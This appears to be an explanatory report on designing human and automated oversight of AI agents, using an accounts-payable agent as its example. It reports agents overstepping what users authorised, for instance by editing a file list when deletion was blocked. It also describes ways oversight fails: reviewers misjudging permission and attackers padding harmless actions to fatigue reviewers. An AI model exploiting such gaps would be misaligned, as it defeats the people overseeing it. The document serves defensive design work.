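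In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied what causes attention to alerts to decline among 112 primary-care clinicians. The clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit, and repeats of earlier reminders lowered acceptance further. But acceptance of a newly introduced alert didn't fall over time. Repetition without new information seems to reduce attention more than the passage of time does, which is a reason to keep an agent from repeatedly asking the same question.

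### False alarms and automation bias

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to respond less to an alarm after many false ones. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, students worked on a task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were real. If operators treated permission prompts the same way, and one payment in 1,000 were wrong, they would examine about one payment in 1,000.

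Frequent false warnings don't always make people less responsive. Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied 495 collision warnings at five US air traffic control centres in 2009. Nearly half the warnings were false, but controllers at the centres with more false warnings showed no sign of missing more real conflicts or reacting more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. Controllers follow the traffic themselves, so they can check a warning against what they already know, while an operator who learns about an agent's work only through its prompts can't check them this way.

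Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system despite other evidence, either by following its advice or by assuming all is well when it reports no problem. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students on a simulated flying task. When a computer aid failed to point out an event, participants missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it 65% of the time, although their other instruments contradicted it. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from medical decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

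The cry-wolf effect comes from too little trust in a warning, and automation bias comes from too much trust in a machine. In many settings they lead people to respond in opposite ways, but both lead people to approve a permission prompt, either because they ignore the warning or because they trust the agent.

The older percentages are a poor guide to agents for several reasons. A drug alert describes a possible problem, while an ordinary permission prompt describes only the action the agent proposes. A doctor who dismisses an alert unread has still considered the prescription, because she chose the drug and knows the patient. An operator didn't choose the agent's action, so if she approves it unread, no person has considered it. Participants in alarm experiments can also learn which alarms are real, whereas a clerk who approves an agent's payments may not hear about a misdirected one for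 weeks. Until then, each approval with no visible problem makes approving seem safe.

The influence of a warning's track record probably does carry over, since it appears among both students and doctors. If the accounts-payable clerk had to approve all 400 of the agent's daily edits, messages, payments and changes to bank details, she would pass 50 prompts in the first hour. If the drop in Anthropic's experiment reflects fatigue, she would then spend the rest of the day at her least attentive. If she had to approve only the ten tier-4 requests, she would never reach 50 in a day and would be less tired. But if one request in 1,000 is wrong, she would see one that she should refuse only about once every 100 working days, or nearly five months.

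## Deciding how many prompts to show

A clerk who sees only the ten tier-4 requests never sees the agent's other 1,990 actions, and one who gets a prompt for everything stops reading. A company can find a number in between in five steps:

1. Estimate the share of harmful actions in each tier.
2. Set a prompt budget, meaning how many prompts one operator can get in a day and how many minutes they can take.
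3. Spend the budget on the highest tiers first.
4. Measure which prompts deserved a refusal and which harmful actions got through.
5. Adjust the tiers, the rules or the budget.

The estimate comes first because the rarity of harm largely determines what a prompt is worth.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose an automated reviewer checks every action and flags the suspicious ones. Some flags are true alarms, on harmful actions, and the rest are false alarms, on harmless ones. The share that are true is

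share of true alarms = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of all actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags by mistake.

Suppose 2 of the accounts-payable agent's 2,000 daily actions are harmful, so p is 0.1%. In Anthropic's first published tests, the automated reviewer in Claude Code missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag 2 × 0.83 = 1.7 harmful actions and 1,998 × 0.004 = 8 harmless ones a day, so only about 17% of its flags would be true alarms. Most would be false alarms because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, even though the reviewer flags only one harmless action in 250.

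| Harmful actions in 2,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 166 | 7.2 | 96% |
| 20 | 16.6 | 7.9 | 68% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 2% |

The reviewer is the same in every row, so a test set in which half the actions are harmful will make almost any reviewer look better than it will in actual use.

One day's audit isn't enough to estimate p. If the company checks 2,000 actions and finds two harmful ones, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 a day, which puts the share of true alarms between 2% and 43%. Finding 40 harmful actions in a month of 40,000 narrows that share to between 13% and 22%. Supplier complaints and corrections in last year's accounts take less work to review than a month of actions, but they miss errors that nobody noticed.

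### What happens to a flagged action

How many harmful actions the company stops depends less on the number of flags than on who decides about them.

| Arrangement | Prompts a day | Harmful actions stopped, out of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clerk decides on every action and refuses 5% of the harmful ones | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| The clerk decides on flagged actions and refuses 17% of the harmful ones | About 10 | 0.3 |
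| The harness blocks every flagged action | 0 | 1.7 |

These rates come from different settings. The clerk's 17% and 5% are the early and late refusal rates in the experiment with 1,053 testers. The reviewer's false-alarm rate comes from ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, and its miss rate comes from a separate set of 52 actions that Anthropic collected. The miss rate, the early refusal rate and the share of true alarms are all 17% by coincidence. All the rates in the table concern programming, so it isn't a forecast for an office that pays invoices.

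However, the last two rows would keep their order under almost any rates. A person who decides only on flagged actions can't catch anything the reviewer missed, so she stops as many harmful actions as it does only if she refuses every harmful one it flagged. She helps by releasing the eight harmless ones. That is worth her time if a wrong block is expensive, but a $400 payment that goes out a day late costs the company only a few dollars.

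### A budget in prompts and minutes

Industrial control rooms have had a budget of this kind for decades. The best-known guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024), the current edition of Publication 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the guide and two standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, all give 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long run. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites a stricter figure from EEMUA's guide, an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes when the plant is running steadily. It also describes a plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

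| What the clerk has to answer | Prompts a day | Prompts an hour | Compared with the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every action | 2,000 | 250 | About 21 times the maximum |
| Everything except reads and drafts | 400 | 50 | About 4 times the maximum |
| Higher-tier actions | 60 | 7.5 | Under 12 an hour, over one every ten minutes |
| Tier-4 actions | 10 | 1.25 | Well under both |

The evidence for the limits is weaker than their appearance in three documents suggests. They rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, according to a version of the article from Emerson, which makes control systems. Chemical Engineering adds that they still need validation by human-factors research. The limits also apply to alarms, which guidance from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines as signs of a problem that requires the operator to act. Most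 permission prompts report no problem. The limits are best used as a ceiling, because a clerk who gets 12 mostly pointless prompts an hour will probably stop reading them well before a plant operator who gets 12 real alarms an hour.

Counting prompts also ignores how long each one takes. Britain's safety regulator, in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, expects operators to have time to carry out their response before the situation gets worse. For a change of bank details, that response is a phone call of perhaps 20 minutes. Suppose the company gives the clerk 75 minutes a day and no more than six prompts an hour:

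| Prompt | Number a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes of bank details | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Large payments | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Blocked actions that the agent can't work around | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Hourly lists of tier-3 actions | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | | 72 |

If the 50 tier-3 actions each had their own one-minute notice, the total would rise to 64 prompts and 114 minutes, over both limits.

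Prompts can also come in bursts that an average doesn't show. IChemE's guidance gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. If all eight large payments for the 10:00 run come up for approval at 9:50 along with a few other requests, the clerk faces a flood even if the day averages fewer than three prompts an hour. The agent should spread these requests over the previous afternoon.

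### Which prompts to keep

A prompt is worth showing if the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the operator's time:

value of a prompt = p × c × L − cost of answering it

Here p is the chance that this action is harmful, c is the chance that the operator catches a harmful action, and L is the loss if it goes ahead. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong and half the money in a wrong payment is lost for good, as in the earlier example of holding payments. If the clerk catches half the errors and her time costs $30 an hour, a one-minute prompt about a $400 payment prevents an average of 10 cents of loss and costs 50 cents. A two-minute prompt about a $40,000 payment prevents an average of $10 of loss and costs $1. The prompt for the larger payment is worth showing even if she catches only 17% of errors, but at 5% it only breaks even.

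The formula leaves out how each prompt affects her attention to the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated that effect on 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulation assumed that a reviewer judges perfectly up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, and 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64%. With a capacity of 50, 39% got through when the reviewer checked every action, and 22% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 72%.

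Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, but it still illustrates how an attacker could exploit a cautious policy. In the simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the person, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. Under a policy that sent 26%, no attack succeeded until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. Someone who wants a false invoice approved could do the same by sending the company dozens of trivial corrections that morning.

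*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes that "fewer prompts help only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter". It compared several approval policies in a simulation that assumed fatigue, and the ranking of the policies changed with the fatigue settings.

### Anthropic's auto mode

The best-documented automated reviewer is auto mode in Claude Code. It has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 14, 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

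Auto mode sorts actions into levels by how much checking they get. Anthropic also calls these levels "tiers," but they differ from the tiers in this example.

| Level | Actions | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reading and searching, and patterns the user has allowed | None |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project | None, because version control can restore them |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and new sub-agents | The automated reviewer |

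When Claude Code enters auto mode, it ignores any user rule that would allow arbitrary code to run, such as one that allows every Python command. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it answers yes, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

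| Test set | First stage only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

For the accounts-payable agent, the first stage alone would flag about 172 actions a day, 170 of them harmless. The second stage cuts the total to about 10 but misses one additional harmful action roughly every five days, which seems a good trade. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from cases where an employee had refused or someone had flagged the action later.

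The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps out hostile text from web pages and files, but it also removes facts the reviewer may need. For example, if the agent cancels a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

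In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. It could similarly take "pay this month's invoices" as permission to pay an invoice whose account number had changed overnight.

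When an action is blocked, Claude Code normally doesn't prompt the user. It gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way, not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. Some limit is necessary because repeated attempts raise the chance that a harmful action gets past a reviewer with a 17% miss rate. If an agent tried three different ways to do the same harmful thing and the reviewer's errors were independent, at least one would get through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³).

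Anthropic's original announcement described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and the August post still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Where automated reviewers fail

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates when they chose harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests for routine server work, many of them vague about what the agent could act on. For example, an agent asked to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" could also see similar jobs that belonged to other tickets. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that affected something the user hadn't authorised and blocked 20% of the legitimate ones.

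Ji and colleagues stress that this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Actions got through partly because the reviewer never checks file edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. When an agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them instead. Among the actions the reviewer did check, it still missed 70%.

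The accounts-payable agent would have the same gap if its harness treated a change of bank details as a reversible edit and exempted it from review.

Another weakness is that the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and gave each a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a model a short report of what changed, and restores the copy if the model rejects the changes. Replacing Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 63% to 7%. Caper also blocked slightly fewer of the safe twins. Both reviewers ran on an OpenAI model, so the 63% doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic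 ships it.

Asking a model to predict the effects prevented about as much harm as observing them, but it blocked 62% of the safe twins, while observing blocked 1%. For the accounts-payable agent, the harness could apply an edit to a copy of the accounts and list every scheduled payment whose destination changed. It can't test a payment this way, because restoring the copy doesn't bring the money back.

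### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

OpenAI added a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and Auto-review checks only requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but Auto-review approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

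Cursor, which makes a code editor, also has a feature called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small model that can open files before it decides whether to block or approve an action, because a command such as "python script.py" doesn't show what the script does. They tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of Cursor's own work, plus synthetic dangerous cases. They also ran the same case repeatedly and treated a mix of blocks and approvals as a sign that the policy was unclear. Any company could run this test with little effort.

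| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the reviewer checks | Everything except reads, allowed patterns and project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox | Actions that no allowlist or sandbox covers |
| What it sees | User's messages and tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results | The action in context, and files it opens |
| What it blocks | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
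| Reported misses | 17% of 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes | 9.7% of synthetic cases of the same kind | No figure given |
| When the person comes in | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total | When the agent stops to ask; 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews end its turn | When the agent has no safer route; about 7% of chats have an interruption |

The percentages can't be used to rank the products because Codex's reviewer checks only actions the sandbox didn't contain, Claude Code's checks most shell commands, and each company wrote its own tests. Cursor's figures cover only interruptions, which don't show whether its reviewer is safe, since a reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt anyone.

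OpenAI's approval figure is also an imperfect measure of the reviewer's judgment. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. That would be a good sign if the users had read the requests, but they probably approved some carelessly, and the figure counts the reviewer's agreement with those approvals as correct too.

Codex has a well-designed way for a person to overrule a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user picks one refused action and approves it for a single retry. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. If the clerk could instead switch the reviewer off after a false alarm, the company could lose the other 1,999 checks that day.

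### Other ways to cut prompts

Automated review works best on the prompts that remain after simpler measures have removed the routine ones. One such measure is having the operator approve a plan instead of each step, but the operator still has to watch for problems during the run.

**Sandboxing** removes the most prompts in Trębacz and colleagues' example, where 93% of actions needed no review. The accounts-payable agent could do its 1,600 reads and drafts with credentials that can't change anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox is only as protective as its configuration. A sandbox also can't contain payments, the agent's most dangerous work, because they have to leave it to be useful.

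**Standing permissions** suit actions that are safe every time. OpenAI advises allowing a precise command, such as one that runs a project's tests, rather than every command that begins with "python". Trębacz and colleagues found a user at OpenAI who had permanently allowed a command that starts a second agent with no checks. For the clerk, a narrow permission might cover payments of up to $500 to one supplier's existing account and expire after 90 days. The harness shouldn't create such permissions from her past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, so a system that learned from it could permanently allow actions she approved without paying attention.

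**Batching** puts several decisions in one prompt. An hourly list of six $400 payments takes the clerk about a minute, which costs 50 cents and prevents 60 cents of loss if she still catches half the errors. The net saving is only 10 cents, but a list also shows patterns that single prompts hide, such as four payments to the same supplier. The agent has to prepare the payments early enough that waiting for the list doesn't make them late. The list shouldn't have an "approve all" button, or she may stop reading it.

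Batching approvals is safe only while the harness can still hold back the actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that human review had contributed to 105 of them, mostly because users had approved everything automatically. The system it proposes keeps an agent's changes separate and lets the user review them together before they become permanent. The agent also sees a summary after each command so it can undo its own mistakes. When Wu and colleagues tested the system, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, but 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. In a second set of tests, harm was no less common with the system (21%) than with no approval at all (20%), partly because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

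*Reframing LLM Agent Security* compared these methods in May 2026 and found that only screening by risk promised both few prompts and high security. It reported no production use of such screening, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both already released theirs.

### Should a model make the decision?

An automated reviewer moves a decision from an accountable person to a model that also makes mistakes. A clerk who approves a payment can explain why, and her employer can retrain or discipline her. A model's explanation of its decision may be unreliable. If the model misreads one kind of request, it will probably do so in every office that uses it, and an attacker who discovers the error can exploit it repeatedly.

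The strongest defense of automated review is that the person it replaces was hardly making a decision. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. If someone approves a payment without reading the request, the company has someone to blame, but the payment still goes through. Willison, who has long warned about attacks on coding agents, accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation.

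Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so if the systems flagged auto-mode sessions more readily, the extra harmless ones would lower auto mode's percentage even if it were no safer.

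The answer also depends on what kind of human review the model is replacing. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. A clerk who has ten tier-4 requests a day, good notices and time to make phone calls is much closer to that group than to a programmer clicking through the fiftieth prompt of a session. She can also find out things that the model reviewer can't, such as whether Harlow Packaging really sent the email about its new account.

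For tier-4 actions, the company can therefore use both. The reviewer can check each action first, and the clerk can decide on those it passes. A reviewer with a 17% miss rate lets through 17 of every 100 harmful tier-4 actions. If the clerk refuses only 5% of those, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused commands the reviewer had missed, 16 still go ahead. If she refuses 76%, the rate among Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who saw an action's combined effect, only four do. Those volunteers saw far more bad requests than she will, so 76% is optimistic, but the range shows how much her refusal rate could depend on the notice and the phone call.

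This works only if the clerk and the reviewer can each stop an action on their own. If the clerk can release blocked actions as easily as she approves ordinary ones, her 17% refusal rate applies to them too, and most of the actions the reviewer caught go through. Releasing a tier-4 block should require evidence, such as the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the account. The company also needs a named person responsible for the reviewer's rules, because the reviewer's mistakes come from people's choices about what it checks and when it blocks.

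### Measuring and adjusting

After a month at the example's rates, the company has about 190 flags. Someone can check each one and record whether the action was harmful. If 33 actions were harmful, the estimates were about right. If only four were, either harm is rarer than the company thought or the reviewer flags actions too readily, and sorting the false alarms by cause will usually show which. When many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises correcting the boundary rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. For example, if 60 false alarms came from one supplier's unusual invoice format, a narrow rule for that format would remove them and leave the reviewer as strict as before.

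Misses are much harder to count. The reviewer misses 0.34 harmful actions a day, or about one in 5,900 of the actions it passes. Someone checking 100 randomly chosen unflagged actions a day would find a miss about every 12 weeks. The company will learn more from supplier complaints, from comparing its accounts with the bank's, and from checking tier-3 and tier-4 actions at a higher rate than the rest.

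The system should keep a separate record of its prompts. AWS recommends regularly checking approval data for signs of fatigue and adjusting the risk thresholds in response. Trębacz and colleagues track how often users overrule the reviewer and which commands it flags most, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes using logs of approvals and network blocks to investigate alerts. The time the clerk takes over each decision is also a useful sign. If her median time for large payments drops from two minutes to ten seconds while the payments stay the same, she has probably stopped checking them.

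In that case, the company should remove prompts from the bottom of the budget, starting with the hourly lists, or give some of the work to a second person. It shouldn't move large payments out of tier 4 just because she approves them all, since errors are so rare that a careful clerk would also approve nearly all of them.

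## Who holds the override

Adding a second person helps only if the company has decided what each person may do. Suppose the clerk sees at 9:58 that a $60,000 payment is about to go to an account she doesn't recognise. If she has to ask the finance director before holding it, and the director is in a meeting until 10:30, the payment will go out before anyone can use the override.

### What makes a person answerable

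It is fair to hold an operator answerable for an agent's actions if five things are true:

- She may stop it without asking anyone.
- She knows what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- She can see what it is doing.
- She has time to act before the effect.
- Nobody penalises her for a stop that proves unnecessary.

Most of this list matches the four components of oversight in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Control means setting limits on the agent, such as which tools it may use, and intervention means pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting it down in time. Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three, but that builders tend to supply it first because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

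Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why knowledge matters. Scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all, and because that fly happened to be typical, the answer fell within the permitted error. Only someone who knew the method and read the record of the run could tell that the agent hadn't followed it. An accounts-payable agent could make a similar mistake by matching an invoice to the wrong purchase order for the same amount, and the totals would still agree.

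Access to the record isn't enough for observation either. In an example Passi and Singh take from another study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read. The laboratory team reviewed most of its runs afterwards, so the fieldwork is better evidence about auditing than about stopping an agent in progress. Nobody has tested whether organisations that supply all four components have fewer accidents.

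Passi and Singh also want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records and escalate a concern. For the accounts-payable agent, the company could write this down in a few lines:

| Power | Who has it | Whose permission they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop one agent | Anyone in the office | Nobody's |
| Stop all the agents | Any operator on duty, after a stronger identity check | Nobody's |
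| Revoke the agent's bank login | The operator or the IT staff on call | Nobody's |
| Ask the bank to cancel a payment | The operator and the payments desk, both registered with the bank in advance | Nobody's |
| Restart one agent | The operator, after recording the cause | Nobody's |
| Restart all the agents | The finance director | A second manager's |

The fifth condition, no penalty for an unnecessary stop, isn't among the four components, but the others can fail without it. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs the company $200 in late fees and staff time, while a wrong $60,000 payment costs it $30,000 on average. By the rule used earlier for unanswered requests, stopping is worthwhile for the company once the chance of an error passes 200/30,200, or about 0.7%. Now suppose the clerk expects a reprimand for a needless stop, and expects to suffer five times as much if she lets a bad payment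 through. Stopping is in her interest only once the chance of an error passes one in six, or about 17%. She therefore has a reason to let the agent continue when the chance is between 0.7% and 17%, even though stopping it would be better for the company.

A promise not to punish may not be enough to change this. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach fails certain safety criteria, and many promise not to penalise pilots who do. But the Flight Safety Foundation has reported that crews abandon only about 3% of such approaches. Most of the others end safely, which probably teaches crews that continuing is fine. The clerk will learn the same lesson from each doubtful payment that turns out to be correct, so her manager should treat an unnecessary stop as a normal part of the work and say so when one happens.

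### The moral crumple zone

A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term in a 2019 paper, comparing the person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The blame they take protects the system and the organisation behind it.

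In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber.

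The operator was at fault, and the idea of a crumple zone shouldn't excuse anyone who neglects the job. But the safety board also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces, and punishing the operator corrected neither problem.

The accounts-payable clerk could end up in the same position. If her name is on every approval, an investigator will easily find it, whether or not the notice showed that the account was new. Passi and Singh quote the announcement of ChatGPT agent's launch, in which OpenAI told users, "you're always in control". A statement like that makes the user the obvious person to blame.

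The harness can make the inquiry fairer by recording the exact notice the clerk saw, when it appeared, how many other requests were waiting and which buttons worked. The investigator can then consider whether a competent person in her position could have prevented the payment. If the notice left out the change of account, whoever designed it bears most of the responsibility. If it showed the change and she approved the payment without making the required phone call, she bears some responsibility, unless she had forty other requests that hour.

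### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich published it in 2003:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to spend on it. If an agent can run for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to 12/3 = 4 others before returning to the first, for a total of five agents.

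The formula assumes that each agent gets attention the moment it needs it. Mary Cummings and colleagues, who studied operators of multiple drones, added waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 3 minutes of waiting at each interaction, the result is 12/(3 + 3) + 1 = 3 agents. An agent waits when the operator is busy with another, needs to recall what it was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. In simulations that Cummings and Paul Mitchell published in 2008, including these waits cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, and the largest cause was operators losing track of the situation. Even when the drones acted by themselves and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the reduction was 36%.

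Three minutes is a realistic figure. If the 12 minutes and the 3 minutes are averages and the actual times vary at random (following exponential distributions), queueing theory gives the wait that comes from busyness alone:

| Agents | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for her attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 38% | 0.6 minutes |
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 minutes |
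| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes |
| 6 | 88% | 5.4 minutes |

Waiting for approval only delays an agent, but an agent that has gone wrong and keeps acting every 14 seconds takes about 16 more actions in 3.7 minutes.

Neglect time is also harder to measure for an office agent than for a robot, because a neglected robot drives into a wall or stands still, while an agent that pays the wrong account looks as productive as before. If the company counts only the time until the agent asks for help, an agent that never asks has an infinite neglect time, and under the formula one clerk could supervise any number of them. The company should instead set neglect time by how much unchecked work it could tolerate going wrong.

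The prompt budget worked out earlier gives a more direct answer for the accounts-payable agent. Each agent sends the clerk 22 prompts a day and takes 72 minutes of her time. She has seven working hours, so she has time to supervise five agents. But five would send her 110 prompts, or about 14 an hour, which is more than control rooms allow. Two would send 44, or 5.5 an hour. That rate is within the budget of six an hour, and the total is below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers refused the fewest dangerous commands.

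A company with 20 such agents therefore needs ten supervisors, although four would have enough time for the work. The work takes 24 person-hours a day in total, so each of the ten spends less than two and a half hours on it and can process difficult invoices by hand for the rest of the day, which also maintains the knowledge that Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose.

### Handover, absence and escalation

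Each agent needs one named operator at a time. If two clerks receive its notices, each may assume the other is dealing with them.

When the first clerk goes to lunch, she should pass on a list of the held actions, the veto windows still open, any paused jobs, and anything odd she has been watching. She remains responsible until the second clerk accepts the list on screen. If the first clerk logs off before anyone accepts, the harness should hold tier-3 actions instead of letting them run when their windows close. About six will build up in an hour, few enough to clear easily. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, a clerk who takes over just before the 10:00 payment run first needs time to learn the state of the work.

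After a poor handover, the people taking over lack the facts they need to understand a warning. In July, for example, OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know about the agents' message board.

Backup staff help only if they are away at different times from the people they cover for. Two clerks who each miss one hour in eight are both away 1.6% of the time if their absences are independent, but 12.5% of the time if they take lunch together.

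Escalation also uses up time before the deadline, so the company should work backwards from the deadline to decide when to send the first notice. Suppose a payment to a new account is due at 10:00 and checking it takes a 20-minute phone call. If the clerk, her deputy and the manager each get 15 minutes to respond before the request moves on, the first notice has to go out by 8:55.

An escalated request usually reaches someone with more authority but less knowledge of the case. A manager who has never dealt with the supplier may be inclined to release a payment that the clerk is holding for reasons that sound vague. The clerk should therefore keep the right to stop the payment, and only the right to proceed should pass to the manager. If two people give conflicting orders, the stop should stand until someone resolves the conflict. A manager who overrules the stop should be named and give a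 reason, so that responsibility for the decision passes to them.

### The duty to let operators stop a system

European law already requires several of these conditions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, monitor their operation, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. If an organisation has reason to think that using a system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

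These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as machinery. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so neither article would apply to it.

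Of the five conditions, the Act best covers authority and knowledge. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no limit on how many systems one person may supervise. Neither article covers what happens to an employee whose stop turns out to be unnecessary, so a company could formally comply and still have employees who are afraid to stop a system.

### The power to order a model shut down

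American proposals mostly concern whether a developer or the government can switch off a whole model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. It covers models whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing. It applies only to companies that offer such a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

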